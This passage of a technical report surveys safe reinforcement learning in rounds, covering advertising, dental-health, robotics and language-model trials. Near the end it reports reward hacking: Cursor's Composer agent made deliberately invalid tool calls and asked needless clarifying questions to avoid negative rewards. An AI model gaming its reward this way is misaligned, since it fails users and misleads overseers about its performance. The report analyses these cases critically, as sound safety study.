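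To make the policies diverse, the method runs all ten in the learned model from the same starting state, measures the average distance between the paths of each pair, and rewards the smallest of these distances. Rewarding the average over pairs instead could let nine policies behave alike while one behaved very differently. The first policy is exempt from the diversity term, so one policy is always optimized only for reward and safety.

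The team tried two kinds of safety rule on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with typical difficulties of industrial control. One uses engineers' knowledge of safe ranges for velocity and other quantities, and rescales every action so that the next state stays in range. Suppose the velocity is 65, the upper limit is 70, and an action normally changes it by anything from −10 to +10. The rule rescales this range to −10 to +5, so a request for +10 becomes +5 and a request for 0 becomes −2.5. The limit holds even for a badly trained policy, but the rule works only for quantities that respond to actions in a known, linear way.

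The other rule penalises unfamiliar actions. It fits a normal distribution to the recorded actions in each situation, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a single action a, such as a bid, it requires roughly

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \ge \text{threshold}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, actions up to 1.18 standard deviations from the mean carry no penalty. If recorded bids average $1.00 with a standard deviation of 10 cents, bids between about $0.88 and $1.12 carry no penalty.

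When ten varied policies gather the next batch, the recorded actions spread out and the permitted range grows with them. Najib and colleagues note that the safety term therefore has less effect in later rounds. The growing range avoids the stalling that can occur in methods tied to a baseline, but it grows whether or not the recorded actions turned out well. A week of harmful $1.12 bids would extend the range toward $1.15 just as much as a week of harmless ones. Only a reward that reflects the harm could discourage those bids.

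The table shows the cost (the negative of the reward, so lower is better) after each round, with standard errors.

| Round | Fixed ranges, no diversity | Fixed ranges, diversity | Familiar actions, no diversity | Familiar actions, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| 1 | 203.5 ± 2.6 | 204.3 ± 2.4 | 199.8 ± 3.4 | 198.7 ± 3.5 |
| 2 | 194.0 ± 4.5 | 190.6 ± 1.0 | 197.4 ± 3.8 | 197.0 ± 1.6 |
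| 3 | 189.2 ± 2.0 | 186.5 ± 1.5 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |
| 4 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 | not run | not run |

Most of the gain comes from repeating the loop. With fixed ranges, four rounds without diversity cut the cost by 27.6, and adding diversity cut it by a further 6.2. That further reduction is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With the familiarity rule, the difference diversity makes in the last round is much smaller than the noise. The experiments were small, with three repetitions according to the text and six according to the results caption.

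Diverse data may also make the learned model more useful for testing candidates before release. With fixed ranges, the model's predicted costs were closer to the true costs when the data were diverse, but this effect didn't appear with the familiarity rule.

Najib and colleagues report costs only for the first of the ten policies, the one exempt from the diversity term. The other nine gather 90% of the records in each round, and their costs may be higher. A live machine that makes products while it learns would incur the costs of all ten policies.

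Counting deployments understates the review work, because a mixture counts as one deployment in the theory but a reviewer has to examine every policy in it. Fifty-two rounds a year with ten policies each make 520 policies to check.

### Returning to a known safe policy

Kitamura and colleagues keep every deployed policy under the limit, exploratory ones included. The known safe policy from which they start meets the limit on expected cost with a margin ξ. (They state the limit as a minimum on "utility", which works the same way.) Before each episode, their method does the following:

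1. Estimate returns and costs from all the records so far, with a margin of error that is larger for less familiar behaviour.
2. If the records don't yet confirm that the known safe policy is safe, deploy that policy and collect more data on it.
3. Otherwise, consider only policies whose cost is within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate, and deploy the one with the highest optimistic return.

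The optimism about return in step 3 drives exploration. An unfamiliar action gets a high score because it might be very good, but the policy can use it only as far as the pessimistic cost estimate permits.

The owner already knows that the safe policy is safe, so the purpose of step 2 is to make sure that step 3 has at least one policy to choose from. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 1% and the safe policy's true rate is 0.6%, so that ξ is 0.4 percentage points. If the margin of error is 0.2 points, the estimate may be up to 0.2 points too high, and the pessimistic version adds another 0.2. The result is at most 1%, so the safe policy passes. With a larger margin of error, the safe policy might fail, and step 3 might have no policy to choose from.

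Once the safe policy passes with room to spare, the learner can begin to move toward better ones. The proof uses a mixture of the safe policy and the best policy that truly meets the limit. Write u_safe and u_best for twice the margin of error on each. A mixture with a share α of the best policy is certain to pass if

$$\alpha \le \frac{\xi - u_{safe}}{\xi - u_{safe} + u_{best}}$$

With ξ = 0.4, u_safe = 0.1 and u_best = 2 percentage points, the share is 13%. When more data reduce u_best to 0.3, the share rises to 50%, and at 0.1 it is 75%. This mixture appears only in the proof, not in the algorithm. It shows that the safety limit always allows some movement toward the best policy, and allows more as evidence accumulates. In the simpler strategy of Huang and colleagues, the engineer chooses α.

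For problems with many steps, the algorithm scores actions by optimistic reward plus a weight λ times a pessimistic safety estimate. A search that repeatedly halves the range of λ finds a small weight whose policy still passes the limit. If even the largest weight fails, the known safe policy runs instead. The number of such fallback episodes grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{d^3H^4}{\xi^2}\,\ln\frac{KH}{\delta}$$

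where K, unlike elsewhere, is the number of *episodes*. The logarithm means that long runs need few extra fallbacks: with H = 24 and δ = 0.05, going from a million episodes to a billion raises the bound by about a third. A thin margin is expensive, however, because halving ξ multiplies the bound by four.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the run meets the limit on expected cost, so nobody gets a policy that breaks it. That could happen with the mixture of cautious and exploratory policies, which only has to meet the limit on average.

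Vignola and colleagues also require every policy to meet the cost limit, but they handle exploration differently in SBSRL. Many methods add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states. The engineer has to tune this bonus, because too large a bonus wastes episodes on uncertain states of little use, and too small a bonus ends exploration early. SBSRL instead treats exploration as another constraint, requiring the policy to pass through states and actions with at least a certain total uncertainty. It gives up reward for information only when the safe policy with the highest reward would fall short of that minimum.

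### From single episodes to whole rounds

Both methods can change the policy after every episode, so they don't limit the number of deployments. Huang and colleagues do limit it, but they leave open how to define safety in that setting, and their mixture protects only the average return.

The safety argument of Kitamura and colleagues should still hold in a semi-batch loop. If the pessimistic estimate shows on Monday that a policy's expected cost is within the limit, that remains true for all 10 million episodes of the week, as long as the environment doesn't change. The bounds on wasted episodes don't carry over so easily. They rely on each episode reducing the uncertainty before the learner chooses the next policy, but a platform with weekly rounds must commit to one policy for 10 million episodes.

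Huang and colleagues adapt the elliptical potential lemma, the counting argument behind such bounds, to large batches, which may help here. In their version, only a limited number of rounds, proportional to d for each step of the episode, can start with much uncertainty about the situations they go on to visit. It looks possible to combine this with the pessimistic limit on cost, but neither paper does so.

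In practice, progress would be slow at the start. The method of Kitamura and colleagues stops using the safe policy as soon as the records confirm its safety, perhaps after 50,000 episodes. With weekly rounds, the safe policy runs for the full 10 million episodes, and the remaining 9,950,000 episodes add little information about anything else. Shorter rounds at the beginning would waste fewer episodes, but the definition of deployment complexity requires a batch size fixed in advance, and each extra round adds another policy to test.

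## Trials in advertising, health care and robotics

Wu and colleagues tested CAL in rounds on a live advertising platform, with one new bidding policy a week for four weeks. At the start of each day, every advertiser sets a budget and a target return on investment (ROI), say $4 of sales for each $1 spent. The platform then bids for the advertiser. As a constrained Markov decision process, the task looks like this:

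- The state holds features of the user and the advertisement, the advertiser's spending and sales so far, the budget, the target, and predictions of whether the user will click, whether a click will lead to a purchase, and how much the purchase will be worth.
- The action is a multiplier k between 0.5 and 1.5.
- The reward is the advertiser's payment if the bid wins, and zero otherwise.
- The cost is *minus* the sales that result from a winning bid, and zero otherwise.

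The multiplier enters the bid through a fixed formula:

$$\text{bid} = k \times \frac{p_{click} \times p_{purchase} \times \text{predicted sale}}{\text{target ROI}}$$

If 2% of users click, 5% of those buy, and a purchase is worth $40, each showing of the advertisement brings in an average of 4 cents in sales. With a target ROI of 4, the bid at k = 1 is 1 cent. If the predictions are right and the advertiser pays what it bids, k = 1 meets the target exactly, k = 0.5 gives an ROI of 8, and k = 1.5 gives 2.7. Because the range of k is limited, the expected ROI can't fall below two-thirds of the target, however badly training goes, unless the predictions are wrong.

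### A limit that every day begins by breaking

The safety requirement is that each advertiser's sales exceed the target ROI times the budget by the end of the day. With a budget of $100 and a target of 4, sales must exceed $400. Sales start at zero each morning, so it would make no sense to enforce the requirement at every step. If sales are still below the target at noon, a monitor needs a forecast to determine whether they will exceed it by the end of the day.

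The written requirement compares sales with the whole budget, so an advertiser who spends $50 of a $100 budget and sells goods for $250 has an ROI of 5 but fails the requirement. In training, Wu and colleagues instead used a ratio of estimated payments and sales. Their appendix gives this ratio as payments divided by sales, presumably by mistake, because that would require advertisers to get a poor return. They don't say which version they used to count violations, or whether they counted them per advertiser, per day or in some other way.

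### Results over four weeks

The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records, 51.2 million from each week. Each advertiser switched among policies trained by five methods, so that differences between advertisers would not favour one method. The total is exactly four times the weekly number, so the weekly number apparently covers all five methods together, and with equal shares each policy would have gathered about 10 million records a week. Wu and colleagues don't say whether each method then learned from only its own records or from those of all five.

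Each cell shows the total payments, on a scale the team altered to protect business data, and the share of ROI violations.

| Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 656.31 / 30.55% | 372.51 / 23.04% | 208.65 / 18.15% | 226.37 / 17.26% |
| CUP | 433.33 / 31.86% | 116.89 / 22.63% | 59.47 / 20.88% | 95.80 / 19.50% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 367.82 / 32.30% | 105.12 / 25.77% | 29.71 / 23.12% | 58.22 / 23.07% |
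| CVPO | 374.38 / 31.66% | 92.23 / 23.44% | 25.20 / 21.38% | 51.06 / 20.52% |
| WCSAC | 270.23 / 30.43% | 96.38 / 25.51% | 0 / 22.57% | 25.61 / 22.70% |

CAL had the highest payments every week. It had the fewest violations in weeks 3 and 4, while WCSAC did slightly better in week 1 and CUP in week 2. CUP had the second-highest payments every week, which is odd because, as an on-policy method, it should be the least suited to learning from week-old records.

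The payment figures don't support ratios such as "CAL earned 2.4 times as much as CUP", because they are probably on a shifted scale where zero is just the lowest value. WCSAC has a payment of exactly zero in week 3 but only 22.57% violations. If its advertisers had really paid nothing, they would have won no slots and made no sales, and all of them would have missed their targets. Only differences between payments are meaningful, and CAL led CUP by 223 units in week 1 and 131 in week 4.

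Payments under every method fell steeply from week 1 to week 3 and rose a little in week 4. Violations fell too, by 13.3 percentage points for CAL and by 7.7 to 12.4 for the others. Perhaps demand on the platform changed, or perhaps all five methods learned to bid lower, which would reduce both payments and violations. The trial had no group of advertisers left on one unchanged policy to help separate these explanations. Without such a group, the results also don't show whether CAL was better or worse than the policy the platform already used.

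### Is 17% a safe rate?

In the last week, about one case in six still missed its target under CAL. If the rate counts advertisers, that is roughly 8,150 of the 47,244. Wu and colleagues call CAL's violation rate "relatively low", which is fair compared with the other four methods. But they didn't set an acceptable rate beforehand, so the trial had no standard for judging whether CAL passed.

The violation rate also differs from what CAL was trained to limit, which is an expected value. A policy whose expected ROI exactly equals the target will miss it on about half of all days if good and bad luck are equally likely, so a violation rate of 17% is compatible with meeting the limit on average. The violation rate is probably more useful to an advertiser, and an owner who cares about it should write the requirement as a limit on how often the target is missed.

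The harm is financial and mostly mild. An advertiser who gets $3.80 of sales per dollar spent instead of $4 has lost little, but a rate doesn't distinguish that advertiser from one who got no sales.

Wu and colleagues report no margins of error. If each method served a fifth of the advertisers at a time and the rate is a share of advertisers, the 2.24-point gap between CAL and CUP in week 4 is about four times its standard error, so chance differences between advertisers probably don't explain it. Luck in training could matter more, since they report only one set of results for each method.

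### Why not use a simulator?

Exploration on a live platform costs money, which makes online reinforcement learning generally impractical there, according to *DRIVE* (2026), a paper on automatic bidding. The usual alternative was to train the policy in a simulator built from past auctions. In *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) showed that this approach can fail badly at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company.

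Ten policies were scored in the simulator and then tested in live comparisons. The policy with the best simulated score lowered performance on the real platform by 2.5%, and the one with the worst score raised it by 3.8%. The rank correlation between simulated score and live performance was about −0.5. With so few policies this could be chance, but it gives no reason to trust the simulator for deciding which policies to release.

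Mou and colleagues found two main causes. The simulator covers only the auction and leaves out the earlier step, in which the real system uses a rough estimate to narrow about a million candidate advertisers down to about a hundred. The simulator also keeps market prices constant, whereas real prices depend on what other advertisers bid.

### Exploring close to the current policy

So they trained on live data instead, with a semi-batch method called SORL. To meet its safety requirement, the exploring policy π_e may perform at most 5% worse than π_b, the policy already in use, measured by the total value of the advertising slots that an advertiser wins.

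During a chosen part of the day, SORL picks each bid from a zone of width ξ on either side of the bid that π_b would make, and at all other times it follows π_b. The possible change in value is then limited by

$$|J(\pi_e) - J(\pi_b)| \le \gamma^{t_1}\, L\,\xi\,\Delta T$$

where t₁ is the first exploratory step, ΔT the number of exploratory steps, and L the fastest rate at which the value of the rest of the day can change with a single bid.

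For instance, suppose a day is worth 100 units, so the permitted loss is 5, and a $1 change in one bid changes the day's value by at most 25 units. Without discounting, a platform that explores for four hourly steps can vary each bid by up to 5 cents. If it explores for all 24 hours, it can vary each bid by only about 0.8 cents.

SORL's bound grows in proportion to the number of exploratory steps, whereas the bound in SPoRt grows exponentially. SORL achieves this slower growth by assuming more about the environment. The value must change gradually with the bid, and the maximum rate of change must be known. This assumption could fail if thousands of slots sell at the same price, because a tiny change in the bid could win or lose all of them at once.

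Inside the zone, SORL prefers bids that the policy in training values highly. It draws them with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\pi_b(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\hat Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where σ sets the spread and λ here sets how little weight the learned value Q̂ gets. If the learned value is wrong, the bids lean in the wrong direction, but they stay inside the zone. Mou and colleagues tested this in simulation with value functions from seven policies of different quality. The worst exploring policy lost 3.52%, still within the limit.

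They also measured the loss on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. With 1,300 advertisers, SORL's exploration lowered the value won by 1.83%, while plain random bids around π_b lowered it by 3.32%. In this trial, unlike the CAL trial, they set a numerical requirement in advance and measured the loss against the policy in use, but they gave no margin of error. The figures are averages, so some advertisers may have lost more than 5%.

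### What the exploration gained

For the full loop, 10,000 advertisers supplied the data, and the team compared the trained policies on 1,500 others or some of the same ones (the account doesn't specify). Over USCB, the best earlier method, which trains in the simulator, the gains in value won were:

| Policy | Data behind it | Gain over USCB |
|---|---|---|
| Before exploration | Records from π_b only | +3.20% |
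| After round 1 | One exploratory batch added | +3.41% |
| After round 2 | Two added | +3.57% |
| After round 3 | Three added | +3.75% |

Most of the gain came from training on real records instead of simulated ones, before any exploration. Three exploratory rounds added only 0.55 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between random seeds. When the team trained policies with ten different seeds and compared them live with USCB, the results ranged from −0.53% to +3.01%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

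A second set of live comparisons, labelled as against the safe policy, shows gains of 3.21%, 0.65%, 0.47% and 0.95%. These gains do not rise steadily, and they are hard to reconcile with the first set because the safe policy was itself trained with USCB. The later figures may instead be gains over the previous round's policy, which would mean that each policy improved on the one before.

The small gains are consistent with SORL's design, which centres its zone on the same π_b in every round. This prevents permitted losses from adding up across rounds, as they can when each policy only has to match its predecessor. But it also keeps all the data within that zone, where there may be little left to discover after a round or two. The safety proof covers only the exploring policy. The newly trained policies may bid outside the zone, and the team found out how they performed by running them on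 real advertisers.

### Noise that lasts all day

A bidding policy tends to undo random exploration. If a random high bid at ten in the morning uses up too much of the budget, the policy bids less at eleven, so the day ends much like any other. Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore add noise to the policy's parameters once a day instead of to each bid (*Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, 2024). The altered policy might, for example, bid slightly high all day, and its records can then be used to measure the value of doing so.

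In simulation, parameter noise and noise on each bid were adjusted to give the same average return. The data from parameter noise included days with returns above 750, which were almost absent from the data with noise on each bid. A wider spread around the same average also means more bad days, which a requirement on average return doesn't prevent.

Exploration can harm the next policy as well as the advertisers in the current round. Offline training methods keep the new policy close to the data, so data from a policy that bids erratically push the new one to bid erratically too. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a little noise improved the trained policy, but a lot made it worse. The best amount depended on the training algorithm, so finding it by trial and error on a live system is impractical. To counter the effect of erratic data, Li and colleagues correct each day's return for luck,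 then give days with high returns more weight in training.

Their safety requirement applies to the exploring policy in every round k:

$$J(\pi_e^k) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,J_s$$

Here J_s is the return of a known safe policy. This requirement is nearly the same as SORL's, but the mechanism that enforces it, called SEAS, chooses an exploratory action at every step based on the reward already earned that day and the predicted return for the rest of the day. Suppose the safe policy earns 100 a day and the floor is 95. If the day has brought 60 by noon and the safe policy would earn another 40, exploration in the afternoon can lose up to 5. If the morning brought only 54, the expected total is 94, already below the floor, so the afternoon should follow the safe policy.

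SEAS can allow an unusually high bid when it would be a good one, while a fixed zone like SORL's excludes it. But SEAS relies on its prediction of the remaining return, which is least reliable after an unusual morning. Li and colleagues report that experiments in simulation and on Alibaba's advertising platform supported the quality of the trained policies and the safety of the process.

### Starting from poor data

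A new advertiser or line of business may have records only from a conservative policy. Yao, Hu and colleagues studied this case in *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026), using the bidding benchmark AuctionNet, with no live test. Their policies are diffusion models, which plan the whole day by gradually turning random noise into a plausible sequence. To imitate a poor start, they kept only training records with returns between the 10th and 30th percentiles.

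Repeating the loop without special exploration soon stopped helping. On the version of the benchmark with frequent rewards, the score rose from 65.3 to 74.9, 77.5 and 77.8 over three rounds, while a model trained on the full dataset reached 102.0. The ISGE method adds two components. The first learns to reconstruct the current policy's plans and treats any plan it reconstructs badly as rare. It ignores factors the bidder can't control, such as traffic volume. The second generates plans that should be rare and profitable, and the next policy trains on a mixture of these and ordinary plans. ISGE scored 103.4 after one round and 108.4 after three. Adding noise to the bids or parameters instead gave only about 82 after one round.

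Yao and colleagues also describe the exploration as safe. They measure the share of exploratory plans that score below the 10th percentile of a baseline policy's results. With ISGE, the share was 0.1% on the version with frequent rewards and 2.6% on the version with rare rewards. With the two kinds of noise, it was between 3.6% and 6.8%. But by definition, a tenth of the baseline's own plans fall below its 10th percentile. By this measure, even the noisy methods were less risky than not exploring at all, so the comparison is a poor measure of danger.

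The limit on an advertiser's cost per sale is closer to a safety requirement. With frequent rewards, ISGE's exceedance ratio, the benchmark's measure of breaches of that limit, was 54.3% after three rounds, down from 97.4% at the start and below the 74.9% of the model trained on all the data. That is still high for a limit described as strict. With rare rewards, the ratio was 20.9%, nearly twice the 10.8% of the model trained on all the data. ISGE had the slightly higher overall score, so an owner who chose by score alone would have picked the policy that broke the limit more.

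### Weekly updates in a dental health trial

The Oralytics trial used the same loop on a much smaller scale. Participants at risk of dental disease each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and a phone app. Before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, an algorithm decided whether to send a message, such as feedback on earlier brushing or a chance to win a gift for a charity. The algorithm aimed to improve brushing quality, measured in seconds.

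*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the algorithm online because it learns during the trial. In this report's terms, it is semi-batch because the policy changed once a week. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, who each took part for 70 days (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024).

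That makes 140 decisions per person and about 11,000 in the whole trial. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the trial recruited around five people every two weeks. At that pace, about 25 people took part at any time and there were about 350 decisions a week, compared with 51.2 million records a week in the CAL trial.

Small batches rule out most of the statistical tests that a large platform can run before release. For example, brushing times might have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and messages, sent half the time, might add 5 seconds. The standard error of the estimated effect would then be about 6.4 seconds after one typical week and 1.1 seconds after the whole trial, even if all decisions were independent. A weekly check could almost never distinguish a helpful policy from a useless one.

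The existing data didn't help with this either. The designers had records from an earlier study, ROBAS 2, which followed the brushing of 32 people for 28 days. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) points out that the study sent no messages, so its records could show how people brush without messages but not the effect of sending one, which the algorithm had to learn. The team ran a pilot with 10 participants in spring 2023, before the main trial.

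A small trial can still check every week whether the system works as designed, and the Oralytics team built an autonomous monitoring system to do this. They needed it because the algorithm depended on outside data. Another organisation developed and maintained both the app and the system that delivered the toothbrush readings. If a toothbrush loses its connection and the software records zero seconds of brushing, the algorithm updates as if the last message had failed. A review of the policy would not catch this error, because the policy is working as designed on bad data.

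Weekly updates give the staff some protection here. A false reading on Tuesday can't change the policy until the next update, which leaves several days to find and remove it. If the data are still unusable by then, the natural fallback is to keep last week's policy. That would cost little, since one missed update means about 350 fewer decisions to learn from. (Missing data can also affect decisions during the week, if the policy uses recent brushing to decide whether to send a message.)

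This kind of monitoring doesn't set a limit on harm. The likely harm from Oralytics is small, because a bad policy sends useless messages until people ignore them or delete the app. For a drug-dosing algorithm, working as designed would not be nearly enough. Everyone in the single-arm trial got the algorithm, so the results can't show whether people brushed better than they would have with messages at fixed times. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

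### Robots trained in rounds

In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) use "batch online" for the same loop, in which a robot learns from large batches of data it has gathered by itself. The method is attractive because most robot learning relies on people to demonstrate each task by hand, and a robot that learns from its own attempts needs far fewer demonstrations.

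A simple way to do this is to train the robot to imitate only its successful attempts. Dong and colleagues found that such methods often improve slowly or soon stop improving, and that guiding the policy with a learned value function works much better. One reason is that a value function can learn from failures, which imitation discards. If a robot drops the cup in 40 of 100 attempts, the value function can learn from those 40 records which grips lead to a drop. They also found that the policy needs to be expressive. A policy that can represent only one typical movement per situation may average two good ways around an obstacle into a path that hits it.

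The robot then depends on the accuracy of a value function, which brings back the risk of overestimating actions with few records. Filtered imitation has a rough safeguard against this because it repeats only actions from successful attempts.

Physical Intelligence (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, added people to the loop. The company starts with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and trains it on stored data for many tasks. For each new task it deploys the model on a robot and collects two kinds of records: attempts that the robot makes alone, and corrections by a person who steps in while it is working. Training then estimates the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than what the robot would usually achieve from that situation:

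$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The model receives this estimate as an extra input during training. This lets it learn from both good and bad actions, and the operator can request good ones when the model runs.

After this training, the robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, they more than doubled their throughput and roughly halved their failure rate.

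For anyone worried about breakages, those two gains partly cancel out, because a faster robot makes more attempts. A robot that completes 10 boxes an hour and fails in 20% of its attempts has 2.5 failures an hour. If it now completes 20 an hour and fails in 10% of its attempts, it has about 2.2. Task failure is also only a loose measure of safety. A badly folded shirt counts as a failure but harms nobody, and a robot can still swing its arm too close to someone while making a perfect espresso.

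A person who can correct the robot during deployment can stop a mistake before the round ends, which removes much of the danger of a fixed policy. The corrections are also unusually valuable data, because they show a good action in situations where the robot was about to go wrong. But they make the policy look safer than it is. If a person steps in before every spill, the records contain no spills, and a cost critic trained on them would rate the robot's approach as harmless. The developers can avoid this by recording each intervention as a cost, which would also give them a measure to check before letting the robot work unsupervised.

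## Language models updated in rounds from deployed use

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the conversation so far and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word, so one answer may take several hundred actions. Training is semi-batch when a fixed version of the model writes a large batch of answers, people or programs score them, and an update produces a new version to write the next batch.

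The risk depends on who receives the answers. Users of a chat service or a code editor act on the answers, so a bad version of the model can harm them for as long as it stays in use. But in many training runs, the model answers stored questions on the developer's own computers and a program marks the results. No user sees those answers, so a bad version wastes only computing time.

Bai and co-authors retrained a model about once a week on fresh human feedback (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the old one, and collected data from several versions at once.

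Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and use it for most of the scoring. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why this requires repeated rounds. A reward model trained on an early version's answers has few very good ones in its training data, so its scores become less reliable as the answers improve. This is the same problem as with the $3 bid, and new ratings correct it just as a week of $3 bids does.

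### How often to replace the model that writes the answers

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested how much the length of a round matters. They started with two copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One wrote answers while the other trained on them. After every s training updates, the copy that wrote answers received the trained copy's weights. Training is online when s = 1 and offline when s = ∞, since the original model then writes every answer.

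Their main method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same question, a better one y_c and a worse one y_r. It minimises

$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho_r}{\rho_c}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where ρ_c and ρ_r are how many times as likely the better and the worse answer are under the model as under a reference copy of it, and β is a constant. Suppose training makes the better answer twice as likely as under the reference and the worse one half as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The formula doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers, so DPO can learn from old ones.

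The team also tried GRPO, a popular online method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. They ran it only with s = 1 because using it on older answers lacks a clear theoretical basis.

For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known solution. For open-ended requests, a reward model picked the best and worst answers to 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two benchmarks for open-ended requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

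| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | not reported | not reported | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

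Offline training was clearly worse. On AlpacaEval, it achieved about a quarter of online DPO's gain, while s = 10 achieved 94%. On mathematics, even s = 100 matched online training.

The results for open-ended requests are less clear. On Arena-Hard, the s = 10 model scored 7.4 points below the online DPO model, well outside the margin of error, but with GPT-4-1106 as the judge instead, the two scored within a point of each other. With s = 100, training on these requests was too unstable to use at the chosen settings.

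These intervals don't translate directly into days or weeks. One pass over the 1,000 requests took about 32 updates, so a round with s = 10 covered only about 300 requests, and a full run of 1,500 updates had 150 rounds. An owner who collects millions of conversations a week can't tell from these results whether weekly releases are frequent enough.

The experiment measured task performance for one starting model, not the safety of deploying each version. Two of its results are still relevant to release tests. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score but cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The resulting version would have passed a test that checked only what the training rewarded. The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, so answers to open-ended requests grew longer during training. To compensate, Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted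 the reward for length when they chose which version to keep.

Repeated rounds can also make a model's outputs less varied. In the mathematics runs, the model's choice of the next token became much less random under both semi-online and online training. The next batch then contains fewer unusual solutions to learn from, just as a bidding policy gathers fewer unusual bids when its spread shrinks.

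### Products that retrain within hours

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests a programmer's next change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on users' reactions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so each round covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

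The reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Training uses a *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ to increase the average reward:

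$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

The average is over actions from the policy under training, so one update makes the existing records slightly out of date. Cursor releases each new version to collect new records. This keeps distribution shift small, because a policy one update later behaves much like the one that gathered the data. But if the loop ran continuously, it would produce over 4,000 versions a year, far too many for anyone to review individually.

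The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Most of the benefit is fewer interruptions for users. If users had accepted a quarter of the old model's suggestions, the new model would make 790 suggestions for every 1,000 the old one made. Accepted suggestions would rise from 250 to about 253, and rejected ones would fall from 750 to about 537.

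Jain and colleagues don't describe any safety test before each release. This may be acceptable for Tab, since a bad suggestion does nothing until the programmer accepts it. But the reward would not detect a security flaw in code that the programmer accepts.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that the company can release a new version every five hours. In each round:

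1. The current version serves users and produces billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and training updates the model.
3. The new version goes through a set of evaluations, including Cursor's own coding benchmark.
4. If the evaluations show no significant decline, the company releases it.

In a randomised comparison with users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The company gives no margins of error for these figures.

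A check for a *significant* decline can miss smaller ones, and these add up over successive releases, as they can under Huang and colleagues' round-by-round rule. At about 33 releases a week, a 0.1% loss per release adds up to more than 3% in a week.

### How Composer avoided negative rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to exploit a gap in its reward. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file. In the first case, the training software originally discarded any record with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

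Making a broken call can score better than attempting a hard task, even though it doesn't help the user. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at a certain task 20% of the time. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call contributes nothing because its record is discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the records and counting broken calls as failures.

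In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but asking another one never scored worse than making a risky edit, so the share of replies with edits fell sharply. The company noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

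Programmers usually complain when a model gives them a useless reply, which provides a check on cheating that benchmarks lack. Jackson and colleagues conclude that exploits are a bigger risk in live training but are also more likely to be caught, and they treat each one as a bug report. That is reasonable for failures that users recognise quickly, since most feedback on Composer arrives within an hour, but it offers no protection against harmful behaviour that users enjoy.

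### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

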